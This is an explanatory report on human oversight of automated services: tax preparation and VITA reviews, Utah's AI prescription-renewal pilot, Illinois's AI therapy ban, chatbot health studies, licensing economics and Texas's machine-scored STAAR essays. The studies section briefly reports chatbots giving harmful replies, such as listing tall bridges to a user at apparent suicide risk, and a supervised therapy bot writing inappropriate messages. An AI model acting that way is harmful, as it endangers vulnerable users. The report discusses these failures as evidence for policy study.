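Two months after the ruling, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results of undercover visits to 19 commercial preparers. Only two calculated the right refund. The errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. In 12 of the 19 visits the preparer left out side income such as cash tips, and in three of the ten visits where the question arose, the preparer claimed a credit for a child who didn't qualify. GAO investigators had visited 19 outlets of large chains in 2006 and found problems at every one.

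These samples are too small to give a national error rate, and the investigators chose scenarios with known traps. But the traps were ordinary, and a preparer could have avoided many of them by asking an obvious question and entering the answer honestly. GAO also used IRS audit data from 2006 to 2009 to estimate that 60% of professionally prepared returns contained errors, compared with 50% of self-prepared returns. People with difficult taxes are more likely to hire help, so the gap doesn't mean that preparers made returns worse, though it makes it hard to assume that they made them much better.

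According to more recent figures from the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, preparers without credentials handle roughly four fifths of the professionally prepared returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Their work accounts for more than 90% of the money that auditors later adjust on such returns.

Some evidence suggests that testing preparers makes returns more accurate. Oregon requires preparers to pass a state exam, and GAO found in 2008 that the odds of a professionally prepared return being accurate were 72% higher there than for comparable returns in the rest of the country. California, which required training but no exam, did slightly worse than average. Results from two states can't establish that the exam made the difference, since Oregon's preparers may differ in other ways.

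TurboTax and H&R Block select and train their own experts, who may well be better than the average storefront preparer, but customers have little evidence to judge them by. TurboTax advertises experts with an average of 12 years' experience and notes in a footnote that the experts report this figure themselves. H&R Block describes its professionals as "including" accountants and enrolled agents, so a customer who pays $75 for a review may get someone who is neither. Neither company publishes how many errors its reviewers find or miss.

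### The free service that reviews every return

The IRS-supported Volunteer Income Tax Assistance (VITA) programme prepares free tax returns for people who earn up to about $67,000 a year, disabled people and people who speak limited English. Its volunteers must pass an IRS certification test, a federal standard that paid preparers don't have to meet.

A certified volunteer other than the preparer must also review every VITA return. The preparer interviews the taxpayer and completes the return. The reviewer then compares it with the interview notes and the original documents, and goes over it with the taxpayer before it is filed. The divorced father would have two chances to mention where his son lives, even if he didn't suspect a mistake.

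VITA returns have been fairly accurate, though the measured rate depends on who does the checking. When the IRS compares samples of finished returns with their paperwork, it usually finds that around 90% or more are accurate, but this method misses any fact the volunteers failed to ask about. Treasury auditors who posed as taxpayers found lower accuracy, though it rose from 34% of returns in 2005 to 69% in 2008. In 2008 the same auditors also visited 28 commercial preparers without credentials, and only 11 (39%) prepared the return correctly. The unpaid volunteers did considerably better, although the test cases differed and the samples were small. When volunteers made errors, the auditors often found that the site had skipped or rushed the required interview or review.

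VITA and a sister programme for older people together handle only two to three million returns a year, less than 2% of the national total. Sites turn away many complicated returns, and people may have to book weeks ahead or travel some distance. VITA doesn't reimburse penalties, and federal law generally protects volunteers from lawsuits over honest mistakes, so clients bear the full cost of any error that both volunteers miss. VITA can afford to review every return partly because its reviewers are unpaid. A company that paid a reviewer $40 an hour to spend 15 minutes on each return would spend $10 per return, much less than the $75 H&R Block charges but a lot for a free product.

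The government also offered free tax software for two years. The IRS launched Direct File in 12 states in 2024 and extended it to 25 in 2025, when nearly 300,000 people used it to file. Users could get help from IRS staff by live chat, but nobody reviewed their returns individually. In November 2025 the IRS told the states that Direct File would not be available in 2026. Han and colleagues report that building it cost $16 million and took more than two years. Their results suggest that a government making another attempt could write the tax calculations far more cheaply, but it would still have to decide whether to pay people to check the returns.

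## Utah's AI prescriptions and Illinois's therapy law

Most American states let anyone prepare tax returns for money, but every state requires a licence to prescribe drugs, and therapists usually need one too. Licensing can therefore guarantee that a qualified person takes part, even when the customer would prefer something cheaper. In 2025, Utah agreed to suspend some of its licensing rules so that an AI system could renew prescriptions, while Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy, even when a licensed therapist supervises it.

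### A free chat and a $39 doctor

Doctronic has run a health chatbot since 2023. Users describe their symptoms and get free information, anonymously by default. They can then pay $39 for a video visit with a licensed doctor. The company gives these details in its proposal to the state, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

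The visit is a separate consultation, so the doctor can ask about things the chatbot missed. But a user the chatbot has wrongly reassured has little reason to pay for the visit.

Doctronic's main evidence of accuracy is a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include the company's two founders. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company cited the 99.2% figure when it launched prescription renewals (Fortune, 2026), but the study didn't test renewals.

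### What Utah waived

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. It signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the renewal service launched in January 2026. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. It covers only renewals, so the free chat and the $39 visits remain subject to the ordinary rules.

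Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The agreement lists 192 drugs, one of which state officials later removed. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. They range from vitamin E, which is safe enough to buy without a prescription, to flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats that needs more care. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

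To get a renewal, the patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary lab tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, the order goes to the patient's pharmacy.

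Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which it says covers identity checks and retrieving medical records, according to Medical Economics (2026). This seems to conflict with the agreement, which requires Doctronic to pay for identity checks itself. The agreement doesn't set a price for renewals.

A doctor takes over if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, the information conflicts, the patient's condition suggests a complication, or a newer prescription has a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. Medical Economics reports that patients whom the AI doesn't clear can get a free video visit. So within the pilot, risk determines who sees a doctor, whereas users of the ordinary chatbot have to pay $39 to see one.

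### How many renewals doctors check

Doctors' involvement decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients in total, though press reports often describe it differently. Fortune and Medical Economics both reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 advance checks across the agreement's nine classes.

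If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug, doctors would check an average of only 1.3 renewals for each of the 192 drugs. Most renewals would be for popular drugs, so doctors might not check any for some of the others before the AI began working alone.

If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients without a dangerous renewal, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000 patients. In the third phase, a doctor would have at most a 10% chance of reviewing any given dangerous renewal in the monthly sample, and the patient might already have started taking the pills by then.

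Utah later set a clearer standard for Legion, a company with a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs. Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with its AI but doesn't set a minimum.

### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages that work out roughly as follows:

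| Result | Of every 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal but the doctor wanted more information | 6 |
| AI sent the case to a doctor, who agreed with its caution | 19 |
| AI sent the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 9 |

The doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. They disagreed when they wanted more information, such as lab results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually approved the renewal. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. In about two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor approved.

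Those two patients wouldn't necessarily have come to harm. Suppose one takes rivaroxaban, a blood thinner that the kidneys partly clear from the body. If the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, the old dose may cause bleeding, and the patient may not know about the decline until a doctor orders a blood test. But if the AI delays the renewal until the test comes back, the patient may run out of pills and have a stroke, even if the test shows that the old dose was still safe.

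The 97% figure overstates the AI's performance because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected. Nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor had wrongly approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI hadn't asked about. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's medical licensing board with concerns about the pilot and urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Utah has begun an independent evaluation.

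A state update after about three months reported no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefits at that point, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

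Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal, so there is no published evidence yet on how patients fare when the AI works alone. Utah has meanwhile expanded the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The new projects cover acne and physical therapy after childbirth as well as prescriptions (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

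### Who pays for a bad renewal

Doctronic told Fortune that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI. The agreement doesn't require this insurance, set a minimum amount of coverage or guarantee that an injured patient will receive anything. It preserves patients' right to sue and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state offices involved.

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility, because courts haven't had to decide. State officials later told the medical board that Doctronic's terms now include changes to clarify liability, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

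Utah also waived certain licensing penalties for doctors who rely on the AI when their name appears on a renewal but they don't deal with the patient. An injured patient may still sue. A doctor on a $39 video visit doesn't get this protection, so the patient is also paying for someone who could lose their licence over a serious mistake.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after the state had approved it, according to a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signers called for the pilot's immediate suspension, citing the risk of automatically renewing drugs that can have side effects or interact with other medicines. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

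The state refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan. This was a good answer for the first phase but didn't address the later ones, in which the AI would act before any doctor reviewed the renewal. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

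Doctronic's best argument is about access, because 24 of Utah's 29 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. Doctors also often renew long-term prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than a doctor who approves a pharmacy's request in seconds. A fair trial would compare patients who use the AI with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and count missed doses and hospital visits in both groups.

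### What Illinois forbids

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* took effect on 1 August 2025, after both chambers of the General Assembly passed it unanimously. It bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent to use it for a recorded or transcribed session. AI may also draft a treatment plan, as long as the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists can't let AI make independent decisions, detect emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes reassuring them when they're distressed.

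Illinois's law goes further than requiring a Reviewed tier. It forbids a chatbot from talking to a client between appointments, even if a therapist reads every conversation the same evening, because the AI deals directly with the client. In Utah's first phase, by contrast, the AI interviews the patient and a doctor approves the result.

The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm caused. The money goes to the state regulator, and the act provides no compensation for clients. Illinois doesn't appear to have announced any fines under the act.

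Because of the law, Slingshot AI stopped offering its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois. The company complained to users there that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. Its point about general chatbots is plausible, though the company has an interest in making it. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and people can still ask ChatGPT about panic attacks. Courts may have to settle whether such a chatbot ever counts as therapy under the law.

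Nevada's 2025 law, AB 406, focuses more on how companies describe their products. It bars them from claiming that an AI can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000, and restricts therapists' use of AI in treatment. Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, regulates therapy chatbots instead of banning them. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, limits advertising and largely prohibits selling users' health data. It also lets a company strengthen its legal defence by involving licensed therapists in developing and testing the chatbot, which is a form of system-level oversight.

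### Someone who can't afford a therapist

At $150 a session, a plausible American price, weekly therapy costs $7,800 a year. A person without good insurance may look for a clinic that adjusts its fees to income, or turn to peer support or religious counselling, both of which Illinois exempts from its law. In an emergency, they can call the 988 crisis line for free. But clinics often have waiting lists, and a crisis line can't replace months of treatment.

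Many people will use a general chatbot, which is available immediately and often free. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

Illinois's law probably benefits these people if they find a therapist to replace a specialised app. If they switch to a general chatbot instead, they may get something less suited to the purpose, from a company that has promised them less. Nobody seems to have measured how many people in Illinois did either.

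### Accurate models, less accurate users

AI systems can perform extremely well on medical cases when no patient is involved. Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported that it was more accurate than generalist doctors and chose cheaper tests. But the study didn't test what happens when a worried person describes their own symptoms and decides how to act on the answer.

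Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the group without an assigned chatbot. The models alone were right about what care to seek 56.3% of the time. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without an assigned chatbot.

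The conversations suggest why accuracy fell. Users often left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Many users then failed to pick the right condition from the several the model suggested. When two users described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

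A doctor who only read the model's answers wouldn't know which symptoms the user had left out, but one who spoke to the user could ask. Doctronic's renewal system reduces the problem by asking a fixed list of questions. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might have more to say.

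Newer products can still make dangerous mistakes. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health service on 60 cases written by doctors, varying details such as the patient's sex and race to produce 960 responses. The service recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies. The test didn't involve real patients, so results for actual users might be better or worse.

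### Trials of mental-health advice

The best-known trial of an AI therapist had encouraging results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, Therabot users with depression had an average 51% reduction in depression symptoms, and those with anxiety had an average 31% reduction in anxiety symptoms. Both groups improved significantly more than people with the same condition on the waiting list.

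Those percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway, and a waiting list is easy to beat. The trial can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, but a waiting list is close to the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment.

Researchers had spent years developing Therabot with experts' help, and staff also supervised it closely, reading its messages after it sent them. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had written, a total of 28 interventions among the 106 people assigned to Therabot. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for an unsupervised chatbot than for a supervised one, which Illinois would apparently not let a therapist offer.

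General chatbots have done less well. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave models messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. The models responded inappropriately about a fifth of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists. In one example, a user who had just lost their job asked about tall bridges, and a chatbot listed some. This study too tested models' answers rather than their effects on patients.

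AI advice on everyday problems may neither help nor harm people much. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a personal problem involving their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, but after two or three weeks they felt no better than the control group. Most participants weren't in crisis, so the study doesn't show how such advice affects people with severe depression.

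### What licensing does to price and supply

The case for licensing is strongest when customers can't judge quality and mistakes are serious, as in midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states that began licensing midwives at different times in the early 20th century and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

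Licensing also reduces the number of people who can do the work. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raises wages by 15% and reduces employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed service more, which offset about 80% of the price increase, but workers and customers together were still worse off. Every state licenses doctors, so the comparison excludes them and is more informative about occupations where the need for a licence is in doubt.

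*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examines a large American platform for home improvement work. Customers responded more to reviews and prices than to a verified licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with fewer competitors and higher prices, but not with higher ratings or more repeat customers.

But customers can't judge wiring inside a wall as easily as a paint job. Ratings are even less informative about a prescription, because a patient may give five stars to a renewal that a careful doctor would have refused. Repeat use of Doctronic, which its co-founder described as "off the charts", is weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

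### Nurse practitioners as a precedent

Nurse practitioners are a closer comparison. They have advanced training, though much less than doctors, and states differ in how much they can do without a doctor's supervision. Doctronic's proposal mentions that Utah has already expanded prescribing powers for nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others to relieve the shortage of doctors.

Supervision rules seem to raise prices. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that tighter restrictions on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. It found no sign that the restrictions improved quality, as measured by infant deaths and malpractice premiums. Those are crude measures, since a poor check-up rarely leads to a death or a lawsuit.

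Access can also improve health. Alexander and Schnell (2019), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, studied states that let nurse practitioners prescribe independently. Self-reported mental health improved there, and deaths related to mental illness, including suicides, fell. The improvements were largest in areas with few psychiatrists.

Evidence on the quality of nurse practitioners' care is mixed. Mundinger and colleagues (2000), in *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*, randomly assigned 1,316 patients to one or the other and found no significant difference in health after six months. But in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), Chan and Chen found worse results in emergency departments at veterans' hospitals, where nurse practitioners could work unsupervised. Using essentially random variation in who was on duty, they found that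 nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer in the emergency department and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days than doctors' patients. Even so, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time.

These studies suggest that less supervision is safest for routine care and for patients who would otherwise go without. Renewing a stable blood pressure prescription fits that description much better than treating a suicidal person does. But nurse practitioners can examine patients, and they can lose their licences. An AI system may also repeat the same mistake with thousands of patients, while a nurse's bad habits affect only that nurse's patients.

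### Whose interests does licensing protect?

Existing professionals benefit when the state keeps cheaper competitors out, and they often help write or enforce the rules. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered people who weren't dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that such a board isn't immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

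Therapists in Illinois have a similar interest. In a press release from the state regulator, IDFPR (2025), an official of the social workers' association called the law a win for "both public protection and professional integrity". The association's members would lose business if clients switched to chatbots. Their warnings may still be right, and Therabot's 13 inappropriate messages suggest the danger is real. But their self-interest is a reason to ask for evidence that a ban protects clients better than a rule requiring clinicians to supervise the chatbot.

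Doctronic's own doctors produced most of the early data on its safety, and the company could gain from a permanent rule that its rivals found expensive to meet. Utah is considering several permanent rules. Under one, modelled on a doctor's licence, an AI system would pass a federal evaluation, complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring and face continuing enforcement. That could protect patients in the Base tier better than a one-off test of 250 patients, but the cost might keep small companies out, much as medical training keeps out people who could safely do part of a doctor's job.

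## Texas school tests: a fee to have a person re-mark the essay

A computer marks most of the written answers on the state reading test in Texas public schools. Students can't choose who marks their test, whereas a patient in Utah can turn down an AI renewal and see a doctor instead. If a score looks too low, the school district can ask for a person to mark the answer again. The state charges the district $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises.

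The tests are the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. A low score can put a student in remedial classes or, in high school, delay graduation. The state also uses the results to grade every campus and district from A to F, and it can take over a district if one of its campuses fails five years in a row.

### How an essay gets its score

In 2023 the Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, replaced many multiple-choice questions with written ones. That December it began using an automated scoring engine. The engine learns from essays that people have already marked, about 3,000 according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, and predicts the score a person would give a new one. It isn't a chatbot, and it doesn't keep learning as it marks students' answers.

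According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the agency tests the engine on marked answers that are new to it before using it on a question. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, and its scores must have a similar distribution to theirs.

The engine then marks every answer written in English. The agency sends at least a quarter of the answers to trained human scorers, partly to monitor the engine. People also mark answers that the engine rates as low confidence, which are often on the border between two scores, and unusual answers, such as very short ones or those with unfamiliar vocabulary. When a person marks an answer, their score replaces the engine's. People mark all Spanish-language tests.

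Students whose districts never pay for a re-mark still get some human review, partly based on the risk of error. But the engine can only flag answers it scores with low confidence. If it gives a good essay a low score with high confidence, perhaps because the student argued in an unusual way, a person may never read that essay unless the district asks.

### A fee that depends on the result

The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* gives the terms for 2025–26. Parents who want a rescore have to go through the district, which submits the request online with a purchase order number. The state bills the district $50 if the score doesn't improve. The same fee applies to speaking and writing answers on the state's test for students who are learning English. The state doesn't lower scores after a rescore, so the district risks only the $50.

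Texas charges a district $50 for a re-mark only if the score doesn't go up, whereas H&R Block keeps its $75 whether or not its reviewer finds a mistake in a tax return. A district with an 80% chance of a higher score therefore pays $10 on average, and one with a 10% chance pays $45. This discourages hopeless requests without charging anyone for the state's mistakes. It's a sensible design if there has to be a fee, although EU law makes some appeals against automated decisions free whatever the result.

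Even with a refund, rescored results can arrive weeks after school ends, and in the meantime a student may believe they have failed. The testing programme also collects $50 when it upholds its own score and pays for the re-marking itself when it doesn't. This is an awkward incentive, though there is no sign that it influences the people who re-mark the essays.

Texas districts were paying to have scores checked long before the engine existed. In *Test Score Woes in Lewisville Could Signal More STAAR Trouble Across Texas*, Michels described a district that planned to spend more than $50,000 looking for wrong scores. Some of its high school students had received zeros by mistake for short handwritten answers in English.

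### From 2,758 requests to 64,489

Texas received 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores.

That is a success rate of about 21%. If the state charged for every failed request, districts owed about $2.6 million, or roughly $190 for each score that went up. The general formula is:

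**fees per raised score = $50 × (1 − success rate) / success rate**

The table applies it to the statewide figures and to Dallas, one of the districts that have requested the most rescores. The older figures come from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), and the 2026 Dallas figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

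| Requests | Number | Share raised | Fees per raised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | About 4,600 | 43% | $66 |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% | $93 |
| Dallas, 2026 | More than 5,100 | 34% | $97 |
| All of Texas, 2025 (partial results) | About 21,600 | 28% | $129 |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% | About $190 |

Dallas's 2024 figure is larger than the statewide total for that spring, so the two can't measure the same thing. Dallas may have counted individual answers or included other subjects. Either way, the growth since 2024 is probably smaller than it appears from the statewide numbers.

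The extra requests in 2026 were much less successful than the earlier ones. Districts made about 43,000 more requests than in 2025 and got about 7,000 more scores raised, or one for every six extra requests, at a cost of more than $250 per additional raised score. Dallas's success rate hardly changed, so the statewide fall probably came mostly from other districts sending in weaker cases. The state had also begun re-marking some of the most promising essays for free, which may have contributed to the fall.

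The growth in requests has at least two plausible explanations. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that teachers increasingly disagree with their students' scores. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, said that superintendents talked to each other and more of them learned they could ask for a re-mark. The number of requests alone doesn't show which explanation is right or whether scoring errors have increased.

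### Why 35% of appeals is not 35% of tests

Districts look for essays that seem to deserve a higher score, especially where a point or two would move the student up a level, rather than choosing tests at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district has 10,000 tests and 300 of them, or 3%, are scored too low. Its teachers send in 500 tests, including 150 of the 300, and the state raises all 150. The success rate is 30%, ten times the error rate. The catch rate is 50%, because the other 150 students keep scores that are too low without anyone knowing.

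The state prefers to cite the share of all open-ended answers on this spring's reading tests that rescoring changed, which was less than 0.5%. This figure has the opposite problem. Districts requested rescores for only about 2% of the 3.2 million students who took those tests, so it can't be the error rate either.

Some of the successful appeals may not have corrected a mistake, because two careful people can give the same essay different scores. Suppose they disagree 20% of the time, and the second score is higher as often as it is lower. Re-marking every essay in Texas would then raise 10% of the scores, even if the original scores were right on average. None would fall, because the agency doesn't allow a rescore to lower a score. A rescore can therefore raise a score by chance, so a district that buys more rescores will look slightly better than an identical district that buys fewer.

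Of the scores that the state raised in 2026, people had originally assigned 42% and the engine 58%. The engine marks about three quarters of the answers, so a score from a person was more than twice as likely to be raised as one from the engine. People get the borderline answers, which are the hardest to mark, so this doesn't mean that they are worse markers. But because their scores also get raised, paying people to mark everything wouldn't end the disputes.

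Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests from 2025, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale, which is more than ordinary disagreement between markers would usually produce. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. Districts presumably chose third-grade papers in much the same way as the others, so selection alone doesn't account for the gap.

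The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if an engine doesn't match human scoring well enough, it stops the process, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked, "What happened in third grade?" The agency doesn't appear to have published an answer. If the fault was in the scoring of a particular question, it affected third graders statewide, including those in districts that never asked for a rescore.

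### The state's defence

The agency's main argument is cost. Its spokesperson Jake Kobersky told Menchaca that marking all the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The agency hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

The extra cost per student isn't large. Human marking for three quarters of the 3.2 million reading tests, or 2.4 million, would cost roughly $6 to $8 per test. That slightly overstates the price, because the money would also pay for marking written answers in other subjects. By comparison, the state would collect an average of about $40 per rescore request at the 2026 success rate. Handling single requests must cost more than marking in bulk, but the $50 fee seems to exceed the cost of the reader's time.

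Still, $15 million is a lot of money for schools, and spending it might not make scoring much more accurate. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin who dislikes the engine, told the Chronicle she would probably rather the state spent the money on classrooms.

The agency also has evidence that the engine works. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, published by ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional education centres, cites a 2023 study in which the engine was about as reliable as human scorers checking each other's work. Critics had noticed a jump in essays scoring zero after the agency introduced the engine. The agency replied that many of the students who scored zero were retaking the exam, and the regional centre says that students had written off-topic answers or none at all.

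A group of districts sued the state's education commissioner in 2024, partly over automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, gave expert evidence for the state that low scores reflected a real decline in achievement. The districts cited their success with rescores, but Chief Justice Scott Brister wasn't persuaded. He wrote that a rescore shows whether the scoring engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

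Brister's point is reasonable for any single essay but weaker as a defence of the whole system, because the agency built the engine to imitate human scorers and lets a human score override the engine's. By that standard, the engine would be wrong if people consistently gave higher scores than it did on a fair sample of essays, but appealed essays aren't a fair sample.

David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, considers the rescores worrying but not decisive. He is more concerned that people will gradually stop checking the engine as they get used to it.

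### Who can afford to ask

More than 250 of the state's approximately 1,200 districts and charter networks requested rescores in 2026, and nearly 90% of those that did had at least one score raised. No published data appear to show whether richer districts request rescores more often, or whether their students gain more from them. The agency could answer this fairly easily, since it knows which districts submitted requests and how many low-income students each has.

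The limited evidence available concerns families. Most students at Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas come from low-income homes. Its principal, Ben Jones, told the Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. The district took that risk for them in 2025 and submitted 59 of the school's tests. Twenty-two scores went up, and seven students went from failing the English exam to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

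For those seven students, a rescore was surely worth more than the $93 that Dallas paid on average for each success. Their parents would have risked $50 on a request that would probably fail, but a district that submits thousands of tests can count on some succeeding, so it can spread the risk as an insurer does. The district also employs people who can read the essays and judge which ones are worth sending.

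But the district has to find the money, and at a 35% success rate, Dallas would have owed about $176,000 in 2025. ATPE, a Texas teachers' association, complains in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* that districts must either accept flawed scores or put up $50 per student. Small districts can send in fewer tests. Alpine, a West Texas district with about 900 students, sent in 79 in 2025. About 37% of the scores went up, so it would have owed around $2,500.

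A district may also have different reasons than a student for requesting a rescore. In 2026, Dallas estimated that free and requested rescores together raised five campuses by a letter grade. In Arlington, another large district, six campuses gained a letter grade and 38 others gained points after an appeal, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. Districts therefore have good reason to concentrate on students just below a cut-off. North East ISD, in San Antonio, reviewed its scores and decided that requests wouldn't help its results or its campus ratings. A district that decides on this basis is unlikely to request a rescore for a student whose essay deserved two more points but who would stay at the same level either way.

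### Corrections without a request

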